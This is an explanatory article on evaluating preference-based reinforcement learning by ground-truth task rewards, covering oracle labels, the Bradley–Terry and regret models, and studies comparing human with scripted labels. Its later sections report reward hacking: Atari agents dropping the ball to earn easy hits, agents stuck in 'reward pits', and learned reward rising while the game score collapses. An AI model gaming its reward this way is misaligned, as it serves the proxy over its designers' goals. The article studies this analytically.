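# Ground-Truth Task Rewards as the Test of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning

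## What does it mean to score preference learning by a task reward?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Two groups introduced it independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Its appeal is that people can often recognise good behaviour even when they cannot write a formula for it. But most researchers who apply the method to control and robotics use benchmark tasks that already have a formula, the task reward, and they grade the trained agent by it. This may not be the right test for a method meant to work without such a formula.

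In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At step $t$ it observes a state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$, and receives a number, the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. The return of a stretch of behaviour is the sum of its rewards. Researchers often discount this sum, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the expected return. The reward is the agent's only information about the task. If the reward is forward speed, the agent learns to move forward fast, using any gait that achieves this.

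Somebody has to write that reward function, and for many goals nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that earns reward without doing what people want. Rewarding only final success can leave the agent with too little to learn from, so designers add reward for intermediate progress, which is called reward shaping. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the agent may then pursue the intermediate steps for their own sake. Benchmark tasks come with a reward function already written. This function is the task reward, which papers often call the ground-truth reward.

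(The phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback", familiar from language models, overlaps with "preference-based reinforcement learning", and authors do not use the two consistently. Kaufmann and colleagues treat it as the broader term, since it also takes in corrections, numerical scores and advice.)

### From comparisons to a policy

Christiano and colleagues set out the design that much later work follows. It keeps two neural networks, one for the policy and one for a learned reward $\hat r$, and it goes round a loop:

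1. The policy acts in the environment, and the system cuts short segments out of the recorded behaviour, in their case clips of one to two seconds.
2. A labeller sees two clips side by side and picks the better one, calls them equally good, or says that they do not compare, in which case the system discards the pair.
3. Supervised learning adjusts $\hat r$ until it predicts the choices collected so far.
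4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise $\hat r$. The agent never observes the task reward.
5. The changed policy behaves differently, which yields new segments to compare.

In the 2017 system these processes ran in parallel. Other implementations alternate between training the policy and refitting the reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies the offline variant, in which the agent has a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot collect more, so the loop runs once. Labels are scarce in every version, so the choice of pairs matters. Christiano and colleagues trained several copies of $\hat r$ and requested labels for the pairs on which the copies disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

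Fitting a reward to choices requires some assumption about how rewards give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, in which the probability of preferring a segment $\sigma^1$ to a segment $\sigma^2$ depends exponentially on the reward summed over each:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

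Suppose the learned reward adds up to 3 over the first segment and 2 over the second. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first is then $e^3 / (e^3 + e^2) \approx 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) \approx 0.73$. Elo ratings in chess likewise translate a difference in points into a probability of winning.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which penalises $\hat r$ for giving low probability to the choices people actually made:

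$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big( y \log p + (1 - y) \log (1 - p) \big)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first segment of a pair, and $y$ is the label, which is 1 if the labeller chose the first segment, 0 if they chose the second and ½ for a tie. If the labeller picked the first segment in the example, the pair contributes $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. If the labeller picked the second, it contributes about 1.31, and the next update pushes the two sums closer together or reverses them. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which changes the 0.73 to 0.71 and limits how much a single careless click can add to the loss.

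The formula uses only the difference between the two sums. Segment returns of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, so the labels don't determine the learned reward's zero point. They determine its scale only loosely. Doubling the sums to 6 and 4 raises the probability to 0.88, and if the labeller is perfectly consistent, doubling them again always lowers the loss. (Many implementations prevent this growth by limiting the output of $\hat r$ to a fixed range.) Grading an agent therefore requires a measure from outside the training loop. Its return under its own learned reward won't work, because the units differ from run to run and the policy was trained to increase that return.

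### Three jobs for one function

A typical experiment uses the task reward to generate the preference labels, score the finished policy, and train a reference policy as the benchmark for other results. *RIME* (2024), in which Cheng, Xiong and colleagues present a method for learning from unreliable labels, uses the task reward in all three ways.

Cheng and colleagues replace the human labeller with a scripted teacher, a short program that sums the task reward over each of two segments and marks the one with the larger sum as preferred. Without errors, this program is the oracle and its labels are oracle labels. To imitate noise, they flip a set fraction of the labels. After training, they score the walking and running tasks, which come from the DeepMind Control Suite of simulated bodies, by the return, the total task reward over a whole episode. With error-free labels on the task of making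 a two-legged walker walk, their method averaged a return of 959, compared with 877 for PEBBLE, the older method they built on. They also train an agent directly on the task reward with a standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), and treat its performance as the upper bound.

However, three of their six tasks come from Meta-World, a set of problems for a simulated robot arm, such as pressing a button or hammering a nail. For these tasks, they report how often the arm succeeds. The benchmark's designers wrote both the success check and the reward that generated the labels, but the two are different functions, so the arm is graded on a different measure from the one used to produce the labels.

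The main reason not to ask people is the time and effort it takes. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds on an average query. In the noisiest setting of the hammer task, Cheng and colleagues used 80,000 labels in a run, which would take roughly 67 to 111 hours of uninterrupted labelling at that pace. Each run generates its own segments, so the ten runs behind a single averaged curve would take ten times as long. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues say that the field relies mainly on synthetic labels because human labels take so much effort to collect. Studies with outside participants tend to be small. A survey in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists some with four or five people and others with fifty.

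Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned these habits into a standard in *B-Pref*, a benchmark that also includes teachers with deliberate flaws. Their score for the locomotion tasks is the normalised return:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the preference-trained policy}}{\text{average return of the policy trained on the task reward}}$$

Both returns are measured under the task reward. An agent that collects 800 where the reference policy collects 1,000 scores 0.8. Dividing by the reference return makes sense when the same reinforcement learning algorithm trains both policies, as SAC does for PEBBLE and its reference. A task that is hard for SAC lowers both returns, so the ratio more or less reflects only the performance lost by learning the reward from comparisons.

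The normalised return, which divides a preference-trained agent's return by that of an agent trained on the task reward, is only a rough measure of performance, for two reasons. First, the ratio depends on where the task reward has its zero. If two policies collect 800 and 1,000 over a 1,000-step episode, the ratio is 0.8. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the returns to 1,800 and 2,000 and the ratio to 0.9, without changing any label or the ranking of policies. Second, the "upper bound" is only the return that one algorithm reached in a limited time when trained on the task reward, so another agent can exceed it by learning faster or from a reward that is easier to learn from. Some preference-trained agents had already done so in 2017. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) reports, as a surprise, that its preference-trained model beat one with full reward supervision on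 Meta-World. A normalised return above 1 therefore does not indicate a mistake, and a value of exactly 1 does not mean that the agent has recovered the task reward.

The practice is current. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a way to transfer preferences from tasks that people have labelled to new tasks without labels. Their experiments include an SAC agent trained directly on the new task's reward and a baseline that learns from labels computed from that reward. They call this baseline an upper bound for preference-based methods. They score robot arms by success rate and locomotion by episode return, and they describe the scripted teacher as standard practice. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a mainly theoretical paper, uses 500 labels computed from segment task rewards in its preference experiments and sets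 the teacher's error probability to zero.

### Recovering an objective and satisfying people

Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function $r$ generates a set of preferences if the labeller prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ whenever the sum of $r$ over $\sigma^1$ is larger. They argue that if $r$ generates the human's preferences, the agent ought to receive a high return under $r$, ideally nearly as high as if it had trained on $r$ from the start. Anyone who knows $r$ can therefore use it to measure the agent's performance.

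(The definition is stricter than the Bradley–Terry formula. Under it, the segment with return 3 beats the segment with return 2 every time, where the formula says 73 times in 100. The learned reward can fit such labels anyway, because a large enough scale pushes the predicted probabilities as close to 0 and 1 as one likes.)

With oracle labels, the preferences are known to follow $r$ because the experimenter generated them from it. Statisticians often test a new estimator in a similar way, by simulating data from parameters they have chosen and checking whether the estimator recovers them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explicitly uses synthetic preferences for this purpose, to test how well a model of preference could do "if humans perfectly adhered to it". Using the same function for the labels and the grade is right for this kind of test, even though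 it looks circular. A low score means that something went wrong between the labels and the policy: too few comparisons, badly chosen pairs, a poor fit, or a policy that exploited errors in the learned reward. The score measures the algorithm, so it would be just as informative if $r$ were an objective that no person has ever held.

The same score measures whether the agent does what people want only if $r$ is what people want. Christiano and colleagues kept the two questions separate. Where they had no reward function, they stated the goal in plain language, such as a backflip, asked a human to judge the behaviour against it, and published videos. They also remarked that having no reward function "is the situation where our approach would be practically useful". This is awkward for the field that followed, because it means the quantitative tests are run in exactly the cases where nobody needs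 the method. Lee and colleagues give the practical reply that no score can be computed without access to the reward function in a person's head, and that a simulated teacher at least permits fast, repeatable comparisons between algorithms. This seems to me a sound defence of the test of recovery.

 It does not stretch to claims about human intent.

Such claims are still common, and *PrefO2O* shows how they arise. Wang and colleagues assume that people's tastes carry over between tasks. People may, for example, favour efficient movement, dislike unnecessary motion and prefer stable handling of objects. They collected 100 human comparisons for each source task to capture such tastes, but they checked the transferred preferences on a new task against the scripted teacher's answers, which they describe as the "true preferences". Suppose the annotators cared about stable handling and the new task's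 reward gives no credit for it. On pairs where handling decided the annotators' choice, a method that transferred this taste faithfully would then score as less accurate than one that dropped it.

The problem is sharper when people label the same task that the reward scores. *PrefMoE* (2026) trains on crowdsourced human labels for simulated locomotion and navigation, and reports the normalised score of D4RL, the benchmark that supplies those tasks. Nothing in this setup guarantees that the annotators rank segments as the task reward does. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the score is a fair measure of success only to the extent that they do.

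Cheng and colleagues came close to testing the claim. They asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a simulated one-legged robot, telling them only that the goal was to train it to do backflips. They then checked the students' answers against a reward function that experts had written for the backflip. The two disagreed on nearly 40% of the comparisons, while random answers would have disagreed on about 50%. The paper reports this disagreement as the students' error rate. The students may have been careless, or the clips hard to read, but they may also have had a different idea from the experts of what a good backflip looks like. The disagreement rate is compatible with either explanation.

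## Why do people and the task reward rank the same behaviour differently?

An expert has since disagreed with a task reward almost as often as the backflip students did (40%), which suggests that inexperience doesn't explain their disagreement. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), a quadrotor drone learns to fly continuous vertical loops (powerloops), and the only human labeller is the person who wrote the task reward. This annotator compared 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips from a simulator, gave up on 64 and called 76 equal. On the other 924, they chose the clip with the higher return 561 times, or 60.7%.

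Guessing would give about 50% agreement, so the annotator's choices matched the reward only somewhat more often than chance. We can learn little from this rate about the kind of disagreement. It would be 60.7% if the annotator firmly rejected the reward's ranking on four pairs in ten, or if they accepted it on about a fifth of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. Random choice is a fairly plausible explanation because the reward formula always yields a winner, however small the margin. The system also picked many of the pairs because the copies of its learned reward disagreed about them, and such pairs are probably hard for people too.

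In two other experiments, people's preferences differed from the task reward's ranking, though neither experiment gives a comparable rate of disagreement. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare clips of Window-open, a Meta-World task in which a robot arm opens a window. Each clip's return was displayed above it to help the volunteers when they were unsure. In one type of comparison the paper describes, most of the volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower return. Because they could see the returns, these choices look deliberate.

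In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) collected ratings of single clips instead of comparisons. Eight participants rated clips of one or both of two simulated robots: Reacher, an arm that has to move its tip to a target, and Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Each participant chose their own scale, with 4 to 12 rating classes, so one person's 3 can't be compared with another's. But even a single participant often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, which a simulated rater would have rated alike because it sorts clips into bins by return.

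A human label can differ from the oracle label for at least four reasons. The person may value something that the reward leaves out. The reward may count something that the person cannot see. The person may make a mistake. Or the person may agree with the reward given at each moment but not judge the clip by the sum of those rewards. Only the first reason is evidence against the reward itself, so it matters which one explains a disagreement.

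### Missing values, hidden terms and mistakes

The Window-open reward depends on two distances, from the window's handle to its open position and from the gripper to the handle. It doesn't measure how the arm moves, so a smooth motion and a twitchy one get the same reward if the distances match. Cao and colleagues explain their volunteers' choices by saying that a clip that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect to someone watching it.

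The richer powerloop reward adds credit at each step for speed along a target circle, up to a cap, and subtracts for distance from the plane of the loop and for abrupt motor commands. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* attributes the annotator's disagreement with this reward to smoothness, timing and visual impression, which are hard to express in a reward of this form. The reward is Markovian, so each step's value depends only on the current state and action, whereas a person watching a clip remembers how it began and can judge the rhythm of the whole manoeuvre. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) imitates this advantage in its test tasks by using oracle rewards that depend on earlier events the current state does not record.

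That explanation is plausible for the drone, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The one annotator had written the reward, so they can't have misunderstood the goal. They could still have clicked carelessly or changed their mind during the 4 hours and 43 minutes of training and labelling. The paper leaves agreement between independent annotators to future work.

In the rating study, some of the "values" came from the experimenters. Kharyal and colleagues told participants to favour slow, controlled movements in Reacher, and to rank staying near the target above touching it several times, and touching it several times above touching it once and leaving. For Hopper, they described an immediate fall as the worst outcome and several hops in a row as the best. A participant could distinguish two clips with similar returns by following these instructions, without any personal taste in robot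 motion. People need to be told the goal in some form, but their labels then partly reflect how it was worded.

Hidden terms are easier to demonstrate because they appear in the reward formula. The drone annotator could see the flight path but not the drone's energy use or rotation rates, and the paper notes that judgements depend on the viewpoint. The largest coefficient in the powerloop reward applies to distance from the plane of the loop, and if the camera faces the loop, a drift towards or away from it hardly shows. Some benchmark rewards also subtract a penalty for joint torque, which no video reveals. Someone who overlooks wasted energy in a clip might well object to it if told, so such a disagreement counts against video clips as a way of asking people what they want, not against the reward. Hidden terms are a less likely explanation in the Window-open experiment, because the returns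 shown on screen included everything that the reward counts.

Mistakes come in different patterns, and the pattern matters for training. Cao and colleagues simulated two of them. Their stochastic teacher draws its answers from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs. Their mistaken teacher flips each label with a fixed probability, whether the pair is close or obvious. On a button-pressing task, an existing preference-based method reached a success rate of 72% with the stochastic teacher. Another existing method, trained for longer, managed 16% with one label in ten flipped, and 2% with 15% flipped. (The change of method muddies the comparison between the teachers, but not the drop from 16% to 2%.)

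The policy trained on the drone annotator's labels flew the powerloop in simulation and then on a real drone. Based on the button-pressing results, the policy should have been useless if the annotator had answered wrongly on 39% of pairs regardless of difficulty. This suggests that the labels followed some consistent standard, even where it wasn't the reward. The evidence is weak because the task and algorithm differ from those in the button-pressing test, and because the annotator also chose which saved version of the policy to fly. Showing the annotator some pairs twice would have measured the mistakes directly.

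### Judging a clip by more than its summed reward

Oracle labels depend only on a segment's summed reward, also called its partial return, and the Bradley–Terry formula assumes the same of people's choices, give or take some noise. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, disputes this assumption and proposes that people judge by regret. Where each action has a predictable result, the regret of a segment is

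$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Here $V^*(s)$, the value of state $s$, is the return that an optimal policy would collect from $s$ to the end of the episode. The first term is the best return possible when the segment began. The bracket adds the reward the agent collected during the segment to the best return still possible afterwards. The difference is the return the agent lost through suboptimal actions, which is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. To turn regret into a probability of preference, Knox and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry formula but replace the summed reward with negative regret.

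Suppose an agent walks on a grid and receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. The value of a square is then minus the number of steps still needed. Take three segments of two steps, each starting four steps from the goal:

| What the agent does | Partial return | Steps to goal at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks towards the goal | −2 | 2 | −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 |
| Pushes against a wall | −2 | 4 | −4 − (−2 − 4) = 2 |
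| Walks away from the goal | −2 | 6 | −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4 |

Walking towards the goal, pushing against the wall and walking away all have the same partial return, so the oracle records a tie for every pair. Under the regret model, a labeller prefers walking towards the goal over pushing against the wall with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%, and over walking away with probability 98%. A person who wants the agent to reach the goal would surely make the same choices.

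Partial return and regret can also rank the same two clips in opposite orders. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. Another car starts out in danger of crashing and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the crash has a reward of −50, the scrape −1 and everything else 0. The first car has a partial return of 0 and the second −1, so the oracle ranks the first car higher. But the first car started in safety and ended with the crash unavoidable, so its regret is 50. The second car could not have done better than a scrape, so its regret is 0.

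When luck affects the outcome, the full definition of regret measures the quality of the decision. For each action, regret is the value of the state before the action minus the expected return from taking it and behaving optimally afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket therefore has positive regret even if the ticket wins, while its partial return depends on the draw.

### People who had been taught the reward

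Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The subjects learned a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50, hitting a sheep costs 50, and each move costs 1 or 2 depending on the road surface. Coins and roadblocks adjust the total slightly. The instructions presented these rewards as dollars and told the subjects to make as much money as possible. The subjects played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. The researchers discarded subjects who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

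In this study, the experimenters gave the subjects the task reward as their goal, and everything it counted was visible on the grid. Missing values and hidden terms should therefore have played little part. Even so, the subjects did not choose by partial return alone. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, Knox and colleagues found that choices still correlated with how much the van's position had improved between the start and end of the segment (a rank correlation of at least 0.3).

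They also measured how well each model predicted the choices, using the same cross-entropy loss that trains a learned reward. Lower is better, and a coin toss scores 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the subjects' actual answers. Regret describes the choices better than partial return does, but still not closely. Part of the mismatch must come from subjects' mistakes, because the designers deliberately made the best route hard to work out from most squares.

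People can disagree with oracle labels about segments even when they are pursuing the objective that the labels came from, so this disagreement does not by itself prove the task reward wrong.

This also suggests another reading of the Window-open result. At every step, the arm receives a reward based on the current positions of the gripper and the handle. A clip that begins with the window almost open therefore earns a high return even if the arm achieves nothing more, while a clip in which the window goes from shut to half open earns less. A volunteer looking for progress would choose the second clip, and might still care only about getting the window open. Cao and colleagues attribute the preference to clumsy-looking movement, but differences in starting position could also produce it. This reading applies less to the Reacher ratings, because each clip covered a whole episode and left no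 later behaviour to consider.

### What the judging rule does to the labels

Knox and colleagues show that the oracle's labels can omit information that the agent needs, so people who label differently are not necessarily worse labellers. Suppose that a safe action earns 0, while a risky one earns either a prize or −10 with equal odds. The risky action is the better choice if the prize exceeds 10. An error-free labeller who judges by partial return ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the labels are identical even though the best action differs. A labeller who judges by regret ranks both outcomes of the gamble above the safe action when the prize is 11, and below it when the prize is 9.

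The grid has a similar problem. Adding a constant to every step's reward can reverse the agent's goal. For example, adding 2 turns −1 into +1, so the agent gains by never arriving. Labels based on partial return stay the same, but labels based on regret change because the shift alters which actions are optimal.

Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited regret-based labels covering every possible pair of segments, any reward function that fits the labels as well as possible has the same optimal policies as the original. The main step in the proof is that segments have zero regret exactly when they are optimal, so a complete ranking shows which actions are optimal in each state. Labels based on partial return don't have this guarantee. In this respect, a person who disagrees with the oracle may give better information about the task reward than the oracle does.

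The theorem requires the algorithm to know that the labels reflect regret, but standard algorithms assume they reflect partial return. With many human labels from the delivery game, rewards learned under either assumption led to near-optimal policies. With batches of roughly 20 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. But the researchers had collected some of the pairs purely to help the partial-return model, and without those pairs the partial-return model produced policies worse than random movement.

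The regret model also rests on a strong assumption, that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, which is doubtful for a quadrotor in the middle of a loop. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) relaxes this assumption by supposing that a labeller adds the reward within a segment to their own, possibly wrong, estimate of the reward that will follow. In its main example, two simulated labellers want a robot to reach the same goal but have different beliefs about the best way there. Their choices differ, but the algorithm recovers the same reward function from both sets. Two people can therefore disagree with each other, and with the oracle, even when they all have the same goal.

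*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reports a human study in which labellers' beliefs about the agent's abilities also affected their preferences. One of its examples of a hidden limitation is a vehicle with an unusual turning radius. A labeller who thinks the vehicle can turn sharply will approve of a manoeuvre that someone who knows its limits would call hopeless. The paper recommends telling labellers about such limits, or showing them the agent's current behaviour between rounds of labelling, but cautions that using technical information may require expertise.

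Researchers can also teach people which rule to use. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), one experiment trained some subjects to judge by partial return and others by regret. Each group's preferences were a significantly better fit to the model it had learned than an untrained control group's were (p < 0.01). Such training may help an algorithm whose assumptions are fixed in advance, but it also means that a rate such as 60.7% partly reflects the instructions. An experimenter could raise that rate by teaching labellers to add up the task reward, without learning whether the reward describes what the labellers want.

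The choice between the regret and partial-return rules makes no difference when two segments start in the same state, both run to the end of the episode, and chance plays no part. The starting values cancel and no reward remains to be collected, so the difference in regret equals the difference in partial return. If a person prefers the episode with the lower return, the reason can't be where it started or where it was heading. If the person could see everything that the reward counts, and gives the same answer when asked again, the most likely explanation is that the reward leaves out something they care about.

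## When do human labels produce better policies than oracle labels, and when worse?

In most direct comparisons, policies trained on human labels scored about as well as policies trained on oracle labels, or slightly worse. On some tasks they scored higher, although oracle labels should have the advantage because they come from the same function that scores the finished policy. Occasionally, an agent that never observed the task reward collected more of it than an agent trained on it directly.

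### Robots and Atari games in 2017

Christiano and colleagues compared human and oracle labels on eight simulated robotics tasks. They trained policies on 700 human labels, on 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle labels, or directly on the task reward. With 700 labels the policies nearly matched direct training, and with 1,400 oracle labels they did slightly better. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as oracle labels to equally efficient.

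The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot that has to move to the right, on which human labels did clearly better than oracle labels. The likely reason is that the experimenters gave labellers written instructions to look first for a robot that was standing upright, and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The task reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. If the instructions explain the advantage, a scripted teacher that followed them might have done just as well.

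On seven Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human labels per game. In most games, human labels did as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of this game are confusing to judge. On the racing game Enduro, human labels beat both the oracle labels and direct training on the game score. The learning algorithm, A3C, seldom overtook another car by random exploration, so it rarely received any reward. The labellers favoured any progress towards overtaking, which gave the algorithm a signal to learn from.

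Each human-label result comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs on the robots and three on Atari. This is a serious limitation, because nobody can tell how much of the lead on Ant was luck. The labelling was also uneven. For lack of time, an author labelled two of the robot tasks (Reacher and Cheetah), and the contractors on Atari worked at different rates, so their labels may have clustered in a few phases of training. The researchers had also removed penalties for torque, which labellers can't see, from the robots' rewards. This was sensible, but it brought the task reward closer to what people could judge and probably made human labels look better than they would have under the original rewards.

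### Why the reward that scores an agent may be a poor one to train it on

A later experiment shows that the Enduro result depended heavily on the learning algorithm. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) replaced A3C with DQN, which estimates the value of each action. The DQN agent scored 1,400 on Enduro with 3,400 oracle labels, whereas the A3C agent had scored 0 with about 3,300. Christiano and colleagues had already noted that their human-label result was comparable to what DQN achieves. So the human labels made up for A3C's weak exploration, and they were less necessary for an agent that explored better.

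Singh, Lewis and Barto gave this situation a general form in 2009, now known as the optimal reward problem. A designer has an objective $R$ that scores a whole history $h$ of behaviour, and has to choose a reward function $r'$ to train the agent on:

$$r^\star \in \arg\max_{r'} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(h) \;\big|\; h \text{ comes from an agent trained on } r'\,\big]$$

If the agent could always find the best policy for any reward, the designer could do no better than to give it $R$ itself. Real agents have limited time, explore imperfectly and get stuck, so the best $r'$ may differ from $R$ and may vary between agents. A learned reward can therefore produce policies that score higher on $R$, in the time available, than policies trained on $R$ itself.

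One family of changes to the reward is known to be safe. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and train on

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policies are optimal. Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, and $\Phi$ is zero wherever an episode ends. The proof idea is short. Add up the extra terms over an episode, with discounting, and each $\Phi(s')$ cancels against the $-\Phi(s)$ of the next step. Only $-\Phi$ of the starting state survives, which is the same whatever the agent does. The agent hears after every step whether its position has improved, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. This is potential-based shaping.

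For example, an agent might start at square 0 of a corridor numbered 0 to 10 and receive a reward of 1 only for reaching square 10. An untrained agent that steps left or right at random needs around 100 steps to get there. If the system cuts its behaviour into three-step segments, only about 3 in 100 contain the arrival. The rest have a return of 0, so the oracle labels about 94% of pairs of segments as ties.

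A person who watches the same pairs will prefer one segment to the other in many of them. Going from square 2 to square 5 looks better than going from 5 to 2, even though neither segment earns any reward. If the person always prefers the segment with more net progress, a learned reward of +1 for each step to the right and −1 for each step to the left fits all of these choices. This reward is also exactly the shaping term for $\Phi(s) = -(\text{distance to the goal})$ with no discounting. The agent trained on it gets useful information from its first step, while the agent trained on the task reward has to reach the goal by chance before it learns anything. After a short period of training, the first agent will score higher on the task reward.

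(Ties were less of a problem in practice than in this corridor. Christiano and colleagues report that they were fairly common in Atari games with sparse rewards but never made up a large majority, and that the learned reward still gained information from them.)

The corridor example also suggests how oracle labels can improve on the reward they came from, as they did in the 1,400-label result. When a segment from square 7 to square 10 wins a comparison, the label doesn't identify which of the three steps earned the point. The fitting procedure may raise the learned reward for all three, which would give the agent some credit for approaching the goal. Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar possible explanation, that the procedure gives positive reward to whatever usually comes before high reward, but they did not test it. The effect isn't dependable. Ibarz and colleagues used expert demonstrations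 to help train agents on either learned rewards or the true game score. The agents trained on learned rewards did better on Pong (19 against 11) and Private Eye (52,000 against 42,500) but worse on the other seven games, sometimes by a very large margin (500 against 12,400 on Seaquest).

### Labels that already contain the answer

In the corridor, the person's labels amounted to shaping because they tracked progress. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, derive a stronger version of this for people who judge by regret. Feed their labels to a standard algorithm, which assumes that they judge by summed reward, and the function it fits is not the reward at all. It approximates the optimal advantage, which is an action's regret with the sign reversed:

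$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards, and $V^*(s)$ is the value of the state, as in the regret formula. The advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. The fitting formula only requires some quantity that adds up over the steps of a segment, so under the regret model that quantity is the advantage, which the algorithm then uses as if it were a reward.

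This mistake is mostly harmless. The expected value of $r + \gamma V^*(s')$ is $Q^*(s,a)$ by definition, so choosing $V^*$ as the potential in the shaping formula gives $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is the advantage. An error-free advantage function used as a reward therefore has the same optimal policies as the original reward. In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent five squares from the goal receives 0 for a step towards it and about −0.12 for a step away. The agent needs no planning, because the action with the highest immediate reward is always optimal.

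Knox and colleagues suggest this as one reason why preference-based methods work well even though they assume a doubtful account of how people choose. The explanation applies only to the extent that labellers judge by regret, and the accompanying experiments used synthetic preferences. It also assumes that the learned function is accurate. If the best action in some state mistakenly gets a learned value above 0, the agent may find a loop of steps with a positive total, and it can then earn more by repeating the loop than by finishing the task.

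### When people's shaping misleads the agent

Ibarz and colleagues compared human labels with oracle labels on nine Atari games. Their agents also learned from an expert player's demonstrations, and a full run used 6,800 labels. The annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Human labels produced a better policy than oracle labels on one game, Beamrider, and policies about as good on most. They produced clearly worse policies on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

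In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent discovered that it was sometimes worth dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit, and it could repeat this for more reward. The annotators' priority may have come from their instructions. Those that Christiano and colleagues wrote for Breakout a year earlier began with hitting the ball, and Ibarz and colleagues say they instructed their annotators in the same way, to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and traps, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died. The game score does not penalize death, and the agent became passive.

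In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. According to Ibarz and colleagues, this preference produced "reward pits", places where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour because the learned reward was high there. One might have expected people to help most in this game, since an agent that explores at random makes no progress in it.

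Rewarding partial progress worked in Enduro in 2017 but failed here, plausibly because drawing closer to another car leads to overtaking it, whereas an agent can keep hitting a ball or hovering near a promising ladder without ever scoring. A similar problem can arise in the corridor. Suppose the person prefers the segment in which the agent is nearer to the goal, rather than the one with more progress. A reward that increases with the number of the square fits those choices. Many systems shift the learned reward so that its average is zero, which makes it positive on the squares near the goal. An agent pacing between squares 8 and 9 then earns positive reward at every step, while entering square 10 ends the episode. Under potential-based shaping without discounting, the rewards for stepping from 8 to 9 and back sum to zero, so the agent gains nothing by pacing.

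Continued labelling can repair such faults, because annotators see the odd behaviour and rate it lower. To test what happens without it, Ibarz and colleagues froze learned rewards from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward kept updating. The new agents collected more learned reward as training went on, while their game score collapsed.

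### An early lead and a late shortfall

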